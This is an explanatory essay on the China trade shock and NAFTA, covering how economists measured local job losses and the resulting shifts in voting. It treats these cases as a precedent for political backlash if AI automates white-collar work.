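# Political Backlash to Trade Job Losses as a Precedent for AI Automation

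## Chinese imports, lost factory jobs and the comparison with AI

The China shock was the surge of Chinese imports into the United States from the 1990s to about 2010 and the local job losses it caused. It fell hardest on factory towns in the South and the Midwest, and voters in many of those places later moved toward politicians who promised to restrict trade. Economists, executives and journalists now cite it as a precedent for artificial intelligence. They reason that if AI takes over office work as Chinese factories took over making clothing and furniture, office workers will lose their jobs in large numbers and politics will change again.

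Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, interviewed Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University, who built an index of 784 occupations and estimates that AI puts 9.3 million American jobs at risk. He expects a "Wired Belt" of knowledge-work cities to follow the Rust Belt, whose voters helped elect Donald Trump in 2016. He thinks displaced professionals will form a more forceful movement than Rust Belt voters because they write well and "know their congressman's phone number". *AI and Jobs* (2025), an essay from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, similarly warns that without preparation, lost white-collar jobs will become "further fodder for populism".

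Others accept the comparison and see it as good news. In *The gains will be substantial*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who says AI is "following the same playbook" and is optimistic because cheap Chinese parts helped American manufacturers become more productive. In the same article, David Autor, the MIT economist who coined the term "China shock" with David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, rejects the parallel. He expects AI to cause displacement, meaning the loss of a job because the work has gone abroad or to a machine and not because of anything the worker did. But in his view, Chinese competition was a pure loss for American firms because rivals were suddenly charging much less, whereas AI will make many firms more productive. AI will also affect particular tasks across the economy, while Chinese imports hit a limited set of industries.

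### From a lost job to a changed law

The argument from precedent depends on five steps. Imports or AI must destroy jobs, and the people who held those jobs must end up worse off. They must blame the imports or the machines, or whoever allowed them. The blame must change how people vote, and the votes must change policy.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. In a tight labor market, workers may find equally good jobs within months. Workers who do suffer may blame the wrong cause. They may blame the right cause but vote on abortion or the price of gas because the issue has low salience, meaning it matters less to them than other issues. A government that wins office on a grievance may do nothing about it, or do something that fails to help. Even if every link had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold only about one time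 in three.

Backlash here means a political reaction in which people change their votes or demand restrictive or punitive policy, so a poll showing that most people are nervous about AI is not evidence of it. Governments that want to prevent backlash or respond to it have two broad options, compensation and protection. Compensation provides public money, training or insurance to people who lose from a change that the government lets proceed. Protection restricts the source of the job loss, for example through tariffs on imports or limits on automation. The American record on compensation worries even business leaders. Angelo reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, recently said the promise to retrain factory workers after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) "didn't work".

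### The import surge

American imports of goods from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $122 billion in 2000 and $330 billion in 2007, measured in 2007 dollars. These figures come from *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013), the study that started most of the later research. American exports to China also grew, but only to $57 billion. American producers therefore faced much more import competition, meaning pressure from cheaper foreign goods, without a matching rise in foreign orders.

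Midway through this period, Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. The Cato Institute's *The “China Shock” Demystified*, an essay from a libertarian think tank that favors free trade, points out that Chinese goods had already been entering at the same low tariffs as most other countries' goods since 1980. But Washington had to renew China's access to those tariffs every year, and the 2000 law removed the risk that it might refuse.

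Economists cited by the Cato Institute disagree about how much the added certainty mattered. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that the law raised imports and cost American jobs. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão credit it with roughly one third of the increase in China's sales to Americans from 2000 to 2005. George Alessandria and colleagues found little effect, because by the late 1990s hardly anyone expected Congress to refuse renewal. Changes inside China mattered more. The government had been replacing central planning with markets, more than 150 million workers had left the countryside for the cities, and foreign companies had brought in technology that Chinese factories previously could not get. Americans who blamed Washington for the China shock were therefore probably right about some of it, but less than half.

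The imports were mainly goods that take a lot of labor to make. By 2007 China supplied more than 40 percent of American imports of luggage, toys and games, and rubber and plastic footwear, and more than 30 percent in 28 other industries, including clothing, textiles, furniture and electrical appliances. In *We Warned About the First China Shock*, Autor and Hanson (2025) point to Martinsville, Virginia, which used to call itself the sweatshirt capital of the world, and High Point, North Carolina, which used to call itself the furniture capital of the world. Some big cities were also exposed. Among the 40 largest local labor markets, San Jose and Providence faced the greatest increase in Chinese competition, while Washington, New Orleans and Orlando faced the least.

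### Measuring exposure

To find out what imports did to a place, economists first measure exposure, which is how much of a place's or a worker's employment is in industries or occupations that a shock affects. The places in these studies are usually commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. The US mainland has 722 of them.

Suppose that 30 percent of workers in one town make furniture, compared with 5 percent in another. Nationally, furniture imports from China rise by an amount equal to 20 percent of the industry's output. The first town's exposure is 0.30 × 20, or 6 points, and the second's is 0.05 × 20, or 1 point. If a town has several affected industries, their contributions add up. If another 10 percent of workers in the first town made toys, and toy imports from China rose by an amount equal to 50 percent of that industry's output, the town's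 exposure would rise by 5 points to 11.

In symbols, the exposure of place i is

Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × ΔIPⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the share of the place's workers who were in industry j at the start, and ΔIPⱼ is the national rise in Chinese imports in that industry. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, use this formula, except that they divide the rise in imports by everything Americans bought from the industry, domestic and foreign, and not by domestic output. The method is called a shift-share design, because it combines a national shift in each industry with each place's earlier shares of those industries.

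The next step is to compare outcomes. If we leave out the toys and factory employment then falls by 4 percent of the working-age population in the first town and by 1.5 percent in the second, the outcomes differ by 2.5 points and the exposures by 5, so each point of exposure goes with a loss of half a point. A regression makes the same comparison across 722 zones. It can also hold constant the overall size of manufacturing, so that it compares a furniture town with a town that makes something China did not export, rather than with a beach resort.

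Comparing American imports directly with local jobs makes imports look less harmful than they are. When Americans build more houses, they buy more furniture, some of it from China and some from North Carolina, so imports and local jobs rise together. In 2013 Autor and colleagues dealt with this by looking at what China sold to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. An American housing boom gives Danes no reason to buy Chinese chairs, so if sales of Chinese chairs rise in Denmark, Japan and the United States at the same time, the likely cause is something that happened in China. The researchers used only the part of American import growth that this common pattern predicts.

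Before the correction, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing. After the correction, the fall was 0.60 points.

Autor and colleagues discuss a few ways the method could still go wrong. Demand for the same products might have risen in all the rich countries together, as in the housing booms of the 2000s. To test this, they dropped steel, flat glass and cement from the data, and the estimate fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. New labor-saving technology might also have weakened the same industries everywhere and let Chinese producers in, which would make automation the cause and imports a symptom. They could not rule this out, but they noted that manufacturing productivity in China grew about 8 percent a year between 1998 and 2007, roughly twice the American rate.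 They also found little sign that the places that later faced Chinese competition had already been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s. That is probably the best evidence against a long decline with some other cause, though it would not rule out a technology that arrived in the same years as the imports.

### How many jobs

Published counts of lost jobs disagree because of the steps needed to derive them from these local differences. Between 2000 and 2007, Chinese imports rose by $1,839 per American worker. At 0.60 percentage points per $1,000, that implies a fall of 1.10 points in the manufacturing share of the working-age population. The actual fall was 2.00 points, so Chinese imports would account for 55 percent of it. But the researchers calculate that only about half of the variation in import growth came from changes in Chinese supply, with the rest due to demand.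 Counting only the supply half reduces the 55 percent to 26 percent, or 982,000 jobs. The equivalent figures for 1990 to 2000 are 16 percent and 548,000 jobs.

Writers often mix these numbers up. The Cato Institute, for example, pairs 982,000 jobs with 55 percent instead of 26 percent. The original researchers have also been inconsistent. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) keeps the share of job losses at about a quarter but puts the number at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. Manufacturing employment fell by about 3.2 million in those years, and a quarter of that is 0.8 million.

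In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) compared industries nationwide, rather than places, from 1999 to 2011. They began with industries whose products compete directly with Chinese goods, then added the effects on other industries through supply chains. Iron ore mines, for instance, sell 83 percent of their output to manufacturers, so they lose customers when factories close. Including these links roughly doubled the estimated loss within manufacturing and added about as many lost jobs again outside it. They also made a separate estimate from commuting zones, which includes losses at shops and services when laid-off workers spend less.

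| Jobs lost | Period | What the estimate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548,000 | 1990–2000 | Manufacturing, from local comparisons | Autor and colleagues |
| 982,000 | 2000–2007 | Manufacturing, from local comparisons | Autor and colleagues |
| 560,000 | 1999–2011 | Manufacturing, direct competition only | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| 985,000 | 1999–2011 | Manufacturing, with supply-chain effects | Acemoglu and colleagues |
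| 1.98 million | 1999–2011 | Whole economy, with supply-chain effects | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| 2.4 million | 1999–2011 | Whole economy, from local comparisons | Acemoglu and colleagues |

Two methods, applied to different periods, both give a figure of about a million factory jobs lost to Chinese imports, so "about a million" is a fair summary. The 2.4 million figure is the top of the range and includes jobs outside manufacturing. American manufacturing lost 5.8 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, and the estimated 985,000 lost to Chinese imports are about 17 percent of that total. Most of the losses had other causes, including the recession of 2007 to 2009.

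### Why workers neither moved nor found equal work

The 2013 study found that the damage was concentrated in the places most exposed to Chinese imports. Most economists in the 1990s would have predicted the job losses but not worried much about them, because in the standard account laid-off workers move to growing industries or cities, and the damage spreads too thinly for any one place to feel much of it. Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure lost 4.5 percent more of its manufacturing workers than a zone at the 25th. The share of people with any job fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and average weekly earnings by 0.8 percent more. Payments for unemployment, disability and income support also rose faster in the more exposed zone.

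Much of the trouble in finding equal work came from the higher pay in manufacturing. In 2000, 40 percent of manufacturing workers without a college degree were in the top third of all American earners, compared with 23 percent of workers without a degree in other industries. A furniture worker looking for another job in the same town would mostly have found jobs outside manufacturing. Even those were scarce at first. Acemoglu and colleagues found no reliable evidence of growth in the local industries that China did not threaten.

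Factory workers in the affected zones became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere. In their 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons but don't test them. Some people identify strongly with the place where they live, and it is hard to leave relatives nearby. Households under strain may not be able to afford to move, while falling living costs and government benefits make staying cheaper. The towns where textile workers could have used their skills were also often losing the same jobs.

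### Places recovered and their workers mostly did not

For some years the evidence stopped around 2007, so it could not show whether workers just needed more time to recover. In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues followed individual workers through Census Bureau employment records from 2000 to 2019. They report results for one standard deviation of exposure to Chinese imports, where the standard deviation measures how much exposure varied between places. About 36 percent of manufacturing workers lived in places with at least that much exposure.

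By 2019, places more exposed to Chinese imports had gained more jobs in other industries than they had lost in manufacturing, relative to less exposed areas. Measured against those areas, and as a share of the working-age population in 2000, manufacturing employment was down 0.8 percentage points by 2010 and 1.4 points by 2019, a loss of about one manufacturing worker in seven. Other employment was up only 0.5 points by 2010, but 3.5 points by 2019. The growth was in clinics, schools, grocery stores and restaurants, and nearly all of it came in industries that pay below the average for comparable workers. The population also grew, so the share of adults with a job was still about a point lower in 2019, although the margin of error includes no difference at all.

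Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Many went to people who had been children in 2000, and many to immigrants taking their first job in the United States. Women and college graduates did especially well.

By 2010, people who had worked in factories in 2000 in zones more exposed to Chinese imports had an employment rate about one percentage point lower than factory workers in less exposed zones. Most of this gap had closed by 2019, but the damage to their earnings lasted. They were less likely to move into high-wage jobs, and those in the middle of the pay scale were more likely to fall toward the bottom. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their wages grew more slowly than they otherwise would have. The decline in factory employment came largely from young people who never entered the industry. MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?* quotes a newspaper remark by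 Autor that adjustment takes generations and "doesn't happen within careers".

This finding is more useful than the national job count for understanding how job losses affect policy. Hiring in a town can be strong while many older residents, all of them able to vote, have good reason to feel that the recovery is benefiting other people.

### Objections to the estimates

Critics of this research mostly argue that the losses were small compared with everything else happening in the economy, or that the gains outweighed them. They rarely deny that some towns suffered. The Cato Institute notes that the American economy had a net gain of about 2.2 million jobs over the same years that it lost up to 2.4 million to Chinese imports, and that tens of millions of Americans leave or lose a job every year. Both points are correct, and they are compatible with nearly everything above because the losses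 were heavily concentrated. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* finds that only about 5 percent of American workers were in industries where Chinese imports grew by 15 percent of output or more.

Consumers gained from cheaper goods, which the early studies left out. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager, whose work the Cato Institute summarizes, estimate that Americans saved $411,000 for every manufacturing job lost to Chinese competition, with low- and middle-income households benefiting disproportionately. When Autor, Dorn and Hanson included lower prices in their 2021 analysis, they found net losses in only 82 of the 722 commuting zones, home to 6.3 percent of the population. This seriously weakens any claim that trade with China made most of America poorer. But each zone's figure is an average over all its residents, so it can hide the losses of laid-off workers, who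 pay less for a television like everyone else but have lost a paycheck. Lower prices are also unlikely to offset job losses politically, because people know when a plant closes, but few trace a lower price at Walmart to a vote in Congress.

Slok argues that cheap Chinese parts helped raise the real value added of American manufacturing by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024, but higher output does not necessarily mean more jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effect on employment in industries that bought from those affected by Chinese imports. Their estimates were imprecise and changed sign from one specification to another, so they do not show that cheaper inputs created many American factory jobs.

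Nicholas Bloom and colleagues agree that Chinese competition destroyed factory jobs but find that service jobs in other regions made up for them. Autor and colleagues accept part of this in their 2025 essay. They say about 40 percent of the shift from manufacturing to other work took place inside the same companies, which closed production lines, mostly in low-wage parts of the South, and hired for design, management and marketing in richer cities with more graduates. Bloom's finding may well be right about national employment, but most of the displaced workers were not the people the companies hired.

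Some critics question the method. According to the Cato Institute, Clément de Chaisemartin and Ziteng Lei found a flaw in the 2013 study and concluded that a sounder analysis of the same data would not establish a substantial fall in manufacturing employment. In a model by Lorenzo Caliendo and others, China accounts for only 15 percent of the job losses from 2000 to 2007. The best reply to these critics is indirect. Researchers have since tested whether the industries that China entered were already following a different trend, and Autor and colleagues report that the large majority of these tests found no problem. Similar studies have found local job losses in Germany, Norway, Spain, France, Britain, Italy and Australia. The results also differ between countries as one would expect, with smaller losses in Germany, which sold a great deal to China, and a net gain in jobs in Japanese regions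 facing Chinese imports.

The hardest objection to answer is that local estimates do not add up to a national total. In the example of the two furniture towns, each point of exposure reduced employment by half a point. Suppose that trade with China also changed employment by one point in every town, up or down, through interest rates, exports or national spending. The gap between the two towns would be the same, so comparing them would not reveal the change. Estimating a national total from the gap requires assuming that trade had no effect on a town with no exposure. Autor and colleagues knowingly made this assumption in 2013, arguing that China was buying too little from the United States to create offsetting jobs.

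Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their totals is complete. The industry estimate of 1.98 million leaves out workers who found jobs in other sectors and the effects of reduced spending. The local estimate of 2.4 million leaves out any of those effects that crossed the boundaries of a commuting zone. They regard the lower number as a conservative floor because, locally, the knock-on effects added to the job losses. That inference is weaker than it looks, since a local comparison cannot detect jobs created in distant cities. The evidence is good enough to conclude that Martinsville did worse than it would have done with a different mix of factories, but it is much weaker on how many more Americans would have had jobs if China had stayed poor.

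## NAFTA and the factory counties that left the Democrats

Voters reacted to Mexican competition a decade before China overtook Mexico as a source of American imports in 2004. NAFTA took effect on January 1, 1994. American trade with Canada was already mostly free of tariffs under agreements from the 1980s, so the argument in Washington was about Mexico. NAFTA eliminated half of all tariffs on Mexican goods in the first year and nearly all the rest by 2000. The industries that lost the most protection were textiles, clothing, shoes and leather, which paid low wages and had many of their factories in the South.

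*Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) found that the counties that had relied on those tariffs then lost jobs, and that their voters turned away from the Democrats, whose president had pushed the agreement through Congress.

### Promises and warnings

Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire, ran for president as an independent in 1992 and campaigned mainly against NAFTA. He argued that companies paying factory workers $12 to $14 an hour would move to Mexico, where they could pay a dollar, and that the result would be "a giant sucking sound going south". He won 19 percent of the vote, the best result for a third-party candidate since Theodore Roosevelt in 1912.

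Bill Clinton avoided taking a clear position during that campaign, then made NAFTA a priority of his first year and called it a "job winner". In September 1993 his administration released a letter from 283 economists, 12 of them Nobel laureates, who wrote that talk of an exodus of jobs to Mexico was "without basis". They argued that tariffs would fall too gradually to put people out of work, but most of the cuts came within two years. Gavin Wright, a co-author of the study, recalls in the American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024) that nearly all economists expected the agreement to benefit virtually everybody after a short adjustment.

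The unions did not believe this. Since the 1970s the Democrats had been the more protectionist party, and organized labor had just helped elect the first Democratic president in twelve years. Opponents held candlelight vigils on the White House lawn as the vote approached. When Vice President Al Gore debated Perot on CNN that November, more than 38 percent of registered voters watched at least part of it.

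The House approved NAFTA by 234 votes to 200, with 132 Republicans and 102 Democrats in favor. In the Senate, 34 Republicans and 27 Democrats voted for it. Most House Democrats voted no, so a voter who wanted to punish the party that did more to pass NAFTA in Congress should have voted against Republicans.

### Finding the exposed counties

Choi and colleagues needed to know how much each county stood to lose from Mexican competition. They started with the industries in which Mexico was already a strong exporter in 1990. If Mexico sold 2 percent of the world's exports overall but 6 percent of its car parts, for example, its "revealed comparative advantage" in car parts would be about 3. They then looked up the American tariff on Mexican goods in each industry and averaged the tariffs for each county:

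Vulnerability = Σⱼ (Lⱼ × RCAⱼ × τⱼ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼ × RCAⱼ)

Here Lⱼ is the number of people in the county who worked in industry j in 1990, RCAⱼ is Mexico's comparative advantage in that industry, and τⱼ is the tariff. Suppose a county has 1,000 clothing workers and 1,000 car parts workers, Mexico's advantage is 1 in clothing and 3 in car parts, and the tariffs are 18 percent and 2 percent. Its score is (1,000 × 1 × 18 + 1,000 × 3 × 2) / (1,000 + 3,000), or 6 percent. The real scores averaged 7.7 percent in the most exposed quarter of counties and 0.3 percent in the least exposed quarter.

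Because the score is an average, it does not depend on how many people work in the industries that compete with Mexico. Adding 10,000 hotel workers to the example would leave the score at 6 percent, so a beach resort with one sewing plant can look as exposed as a mill town. This probably adds more noise than bias to the comparison. The job estimates barely changed when the researchers separately accounted for each county's dependence on manufacturing.

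The design is cleaner in two ways than the one Autor and colleagues used to study trade with China. It relies on tariffs set before the agreement rather than actual imports, so it needs no correction for changes in American demand. Its annual data also let the researchers check whether the exposed counties were already falling behind before 1994.

### Jobs fell and people stayed

From the mid-1980s to 1993, employment followed the same path in counties more and less exposed to NAFTA. The more exposed counties began to fall behind in 1994, and the gap widened steadily. In a 2022 draft, Choi and colleagues estimate that by 2000 employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had fallen by about 4 to 7 percent relative to the least exposed, depending on which other differences between counties they controlled for. That is about 2 to 3 jobs for every 100 working-age residents. Nearly all the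 losses through 1997 were in manufacturing.

Few people left, as in the places that later faced Chinese competition. The researchers could rule out a relative population decline of more than about 1.5 percent by 2000. Government benefits made up for little of the lost work. New disability awards amounted to less than a tenth of the job losses, and applications to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers displaced by trade, were fewer still.

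The researchers compared counties, and they say this cannot show whether NAFTA was good or bad for the country as a whole. Some other economists have found a small overall gain.

### How the votes moved

Before NAFTA, the counties most exposed to it were the most Democratic in the country in both presidential and House elections. They began moving toward the Republicans in the mid-1990s. By the early 2000s, the Republican share of their presidential vote had risen about five percentage points relative to the least exposed counties, and the Democratic share had fallen by about as much. A shift of that size would give Republicans a lead of more than ten points in a county that had been evenly split. In House elections, the shift was 4.4 points, according to Choi and colleagues' 2021 draft, in counties where Republicans had been getting only 38 percent of the vote.

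Several of the most exposed states, including Kentucky, Louisiana, Arkansas, Missouri and Tennessee, went from Clinton in 1996 to George W. Bush in 2000. Gore would have become president if he had won Tennessee. The study can't establish that NAFTA cost him the election, because it only measures how voting in exposed places changed relative to other places, as do the local estimates for China.

County results also don't show which people changed their minds, so the researchers used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asks people whether they favor new limits on imports and places them on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. In every survey from 1986 to 1992 that asked about imports, people who wanted limits leaned more Democratic than others did. By 1996 the difference had disappeared. The shift was more than half as large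 as the partisan gap between men and women.

About 750 people answered the survey in both 1992 and 1994. About 26 percent of them moved toward the Republicans between the two interviews, and those who had favored import limits in 1992 were eight percentage points more likely to do so than the rest. This is the study's best evidence about individuals, because it records their views on trade before the fight over NAFTA could have changed them. But a move along the scale can also mean that an independent started to lean Republican or a weak Republican became a strong one, so not everyone who moved was a Democrat leaving the party.

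### Why voters punished the Democrats

Race, religion and social views strongly influenced who left the Democrats. Among people who favored import limits, the shift was larger for whites than for others, and especially large for white men and whites without a college degree. It was also larger in the South, among opponents of abortion and among weekly churchgoers. Black and other nonwhite Southerners had views on trade similar to those of white Southerners but shifted much less.

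The historian Timothy Minchin, whose work Choi and colleagues draw on, offers an explanation. Many textile workers in the 1980s already agreed with Republicans about abortion and guns but voted for Democrats because they expected them to protect their jobs from imports. Once a Democratic president had championed NAFTA, trade was no longer a reason to prefer his party. If both parties favored free trade, a mill worker could vote based on guns even if he didn't believe Republicans would bring the tariffs back. Black mill workers who were equally angry about NAFTA still had other reasons to stay with the Democrats, including civil rights.

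This seems to me the most important finding for anyone using NAFTA as a precedent, because it means the political backlash to job losses depends on what the affected workers expected from each party.

Republicans cast more of the votes for NAFTA than Democrats did but lost less support over it, because few workers in the factory counties had counted on Republicans to stop it. If AI displaces workers, the party they had trusted to protect them could likewise lose more support than the party that did more to allow the displacement.

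By the autumn of 1994, tariffs had been falling for less than a year and most of the eventual job losses were still to come, yet opponents of imports were already moving away from the Democrats. Wright distinguishes between an immediate effect, from people who followed the fight in Congress and were furious about the vote, and a slower one, as plants closed and people blamed whoever was in power. The immediate effect depended on publicity, and 1992 and 1993 were the only years between the 1980s and 2005 when all three network news programs substantially increased their coverage of trade, imports and jobs.

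### Other explanations for the shift

White Southerners had many other reasons to become Republicans in the 1990s. Clinton tried to let gay people serve openly in the military and to overhaul health insurance, and Newt Gingrich led a national Republican campaign for Congress in 1994. If opponents of imports were more conservative on these issues, trade might have had little to do with their change of party.

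Choi and colleagues tested this with the people interviewed twice. Controlling for their views on abortion, immigration, government aid to Black Americans, gay people in the military, health reform and term limits made little difference to the trade result. Views on abortion and race predicted which party a person belonged to in 1992 well but predicted who switched afterward poorly, probably because most people with conservative views on them were already Republicans. Weekly churchgoers, however, did move toward the Republicans, by about as much as opponents of imports did. The two groups overlapped no more than chance would predict, so religion does not explain the trade result, but the churchgoers' shift means that NAFTA was only one cause of the realignment.

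Education poses a harder problem. When the researchers allowed counties with fewer college graduates to have a separate voting trend, the estimated effect of NAFTA on votes shrank, though most of the estimates for the Democratic vote remained statistically significant. They argue that education is a proxy for opinions about trade, since people without degrees are more hostile to imports. The individual surveys support this argument, because opponents of imports moved toward the Republicans even compared with people of similar education. Still, less educated counties may have been moving right for several reasons at once, so the five-point estimate is best read as the upper part of a range.

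The decline of the Southern textile industry does not explain the job losses as well as it first appears to. Employment in textile mills held steady at half a million in the early 1990s and began to drop quickly only in the middle of the decade. The peso's collapse in December 1994 made all Mexican goods cheaper, but that should have hurt every industry in which Mexico was a strong exporter, whether or not a tariff had protected it. The researchers found that job losses were greater where tariffs had given more protection. Accounting for Chinese competition or the end of international textile quotas did not change the job estimates much.

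Finally, a change in who lived in the exposed counties does not seem to explain their change in votes. Their populations grew at about the same rate as elsewhere, and the researchers found no unusual change among white, Black or working-age residents. These figures could hide Democrats moving out while Republicans moved in, but the survey that followed the same people from 1992 to 1994 found that individuals changed their allegiance.

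### What replaced NAFTA

The shift in votes did not change trade policy for a quarter of a century. Clinton boasted in a 1996 debate of more than 200 further trade agreements, and most of the Republicans who gained support in the exposed counties also favored free trade. Barack Obama attacked NAFTA in the 2008 Democratic primary, but it remained in force throughout his presidency. Donald Trump called it "the worst trade deal maybe ever signed anywhere" in 2016, and in 2020 he signed the law that replaced it with the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA).

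The USMCA's main changes for workers concerned the car industry and Mexican unions. To cross the border without a tariff, a car must now have 75 percent North American content, up from 62.5 percent. At least 40 percent of its value, or 45 percent for a pickup truck, must come from plants that pay an average of $16 an hour or more. Few Mexican plants pay that much, so the rule favors American and Canadian ones. Mexico also agreed to let workers vote by secret ballot on their unions and contracts, and the United States can now penalize individual Mexican factories that deny workers these rights. NAFTA had left labor standards to a side agreement that was hard to enforce.

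Most trade remained free of tariffs under the USMCA. Clothing and shoes, which were among the industries NAFTA had exposed most, could still enter duty-free from Mexico if they met the rules on where their materials came from. The agreement also contained no compensation for people who had lost their jobs in the 1990s, and a weaver who was 45 when her mill closed in 1996 was 69 by the time it took effect.

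Ending free trade with Mexico would have created a new set of losers. Auer, Bonadio and Levchenko, in *The Economics and Politics of Revoking NAFTA*, estimate that revoking the agreement would have made Americans about 0.2 percent worse off on average, with effects on workers ranging from a loss of 2.7 percent in some industries to a gain of 2.26 percent in others. Many companies had built their supply chains around the agreement, so restoring the old tariffs would not have returned the economy to what it was in 1993.

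The USMCA's future has also become uncertain. On July 1, 2026, the Trump administration declined to extend the agreement to 2042, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026). It stays in force until 2036, with a review every year. Washington has also imposed tariffs outside the agreement. In late October, Mexico still faced duties of 50 percent on steel and 25 percent on cars, according to The Rio Times' *Trump Says Mexico Tariff Deal Near, 23 Oct* (2026). Barber's *The Tariff Deal Sheinbaum Wants* (2026) reports that in early December negotiators were trying to finish a deal to lower them in time for a summit in Florida on December 14 and 15.

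## How places exposed to Chinese imports voted

After NAFTA, the factory counties turned against the Democrats within a few years. The political effects of Chinese imports took longer to appear and are harder to interpret. From 2010 onward, places facing more Chinese competition were more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. But the Republican share of the vote in those places barely changed, and in the years before 2010 their voters had leaned toward the Democrats.

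In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues tracked television viewing, campaign donations and elections through 2016. They report "strong though not definitive evidence" of an ideological realignment in the places most exposed to Chinese imports, though the evidence is stronger for some of their results than for others.

### Matching imports to congressional districts

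The data on jobs and imports describe commuting zones, but Americans elect House members by district, and district lines cut across counties and zones. Autor and colleagues therefore divided the mainland into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county with one of 432 congressional districts. For example, Rowan County, North Carolina, had voters in the 5th, 8th and 12th districts, so they split it into three pieces and assigned each the exposure to Chinese imports of the Charlotte commuting zone, to which the county belongs.

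A district's exposure is the average exposure of the zones it overlaps, weighted by the share of the district's voting-age population living in each. If 60 percent of a district's adults live in a zone with an exposure of 1 point and 40 percent in a zone with an exposure of half a point, the district's exposure is 0.8 points. The researchers used the same shift-share formula as in their work on jobs, and the same correction based on China's exports to eight other rich countries.

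The main comparison runs from 2002 to 2010, when Chinese imports were growing fastest and most districts kept their boundaries. Before the 2012 election, states redrew 425 of the 432 districts. A redrawn district can switch parties without any voter changing their mind. In the election years when some states redrew their maps, about 16 percent of districts with new boundaries switched parties, compared with 4 percent of the others.

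To extend the comparison to 2016, the researchers left out the change between 2010 and 2012, when district boundaries were redrawn, and added up the changes before and after. In the part of Montgomery County, Alabama, that belonged to the 2nd district, the Republican vote share fell from 64 percent in 2002 to 41 percent in 2010. The new map kept 85 percent of those residents in the 2nd district, where the Republican share rose 11 points from 2012 to 2016, and moved 15 percent to the 7th, where it fell 4 points. The total change is −23 + 0.85 × 11 − 0.15 × 4, or about −14 points. This method avoids counting the effect of redrawn boundaries as a change in how people voted, but it also omits any real change in voters' preferences between 2010 and 2012.

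### News, donations and elections

The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The last column shows each estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate could be by chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this ratio is about 2 or more.

| Outcome | Period | Difference in the more exposed place | Ratio to standard error |
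|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 points | 2.0 |
| Donations from liberal donors | 2002–2010 | +35% | 2.3 |
| Donations from moderate donors | 2002–2010 | +12% | 1.2 |
| Donations from conservative donors | 2002–2010 | +23% | 1.7 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | 2.0 |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | 0.2 |
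| Chance that a conservative Republican wins the House seat | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points | 1.7 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points | 1.9 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 point | 1.9 |

In exposed places, a larger share of cable news viewers chose Fox News, though people there watched no more cable news than people elsewhere. MSNBC lost about three-fifths of the audience that Fox News gained, and CNN lost the rest. Most of the shift had happened by 2008. On a typical weekday evening in November 2004, only about 2.4 percent of households with a television were watching any of the three channels.

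To study donations, the researchers used a database that infers donors' politics from the candidates they support. The National Rifle Association is near one end of its scale and the Service Employees International Union is near the other. They divided donors into liberal, moderate and conservative groups, each of which had given a third of the money in 2002. Donations from the liberal and conservative groups then grew faster in exposed districts, with no clear change among moderates. By 2016 the gap for liberal donors had widened to 55 percent. The gap for conservative donors was not statistically significant in 2010, and the 2016 estimate of 26 percent was even less certain, at 1.4 times its standard error, so the evidence that Chinese competition mobilized donors is stronger for the left than for the right.

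Chinese imports had a small effect on the presidential vote. Choi and colleagues found a shift of about five points after NAFTA, but they compared the most exposed quarter of counties with the least exposed quarter, a wider gap in exposure than the estimate for Chinese imports uses. Changes in the Republican presidential vote from 2000 to 2016 had a standard deviation of about 10 points across counties, so Chinese imports explain very little of why some counties shifted more than others.

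A one-point shift can still decide a close election. Autor and colleagues calculate that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency. They call the exercise notional because it assumes that imports affected the election only through these local differences in the vote. Many things could have decided an election that close, so the calculation isn't a good reason to think trade was the main cause of Trump's victory.

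### More seats without more votes

Republicans became much more likely to win House seats in exposed districts, although their overall vote share there did not rise. This can happen when a party gains votes in close districts and loses them in districts it holds comfortably. Suppose a party has 40, 48 and 65 percent of the vote in three districts. If its share rises to 52 percent in the second and falls to 61 percent in the third, its average stays at 51 percent, but it wins two seats instead of one.

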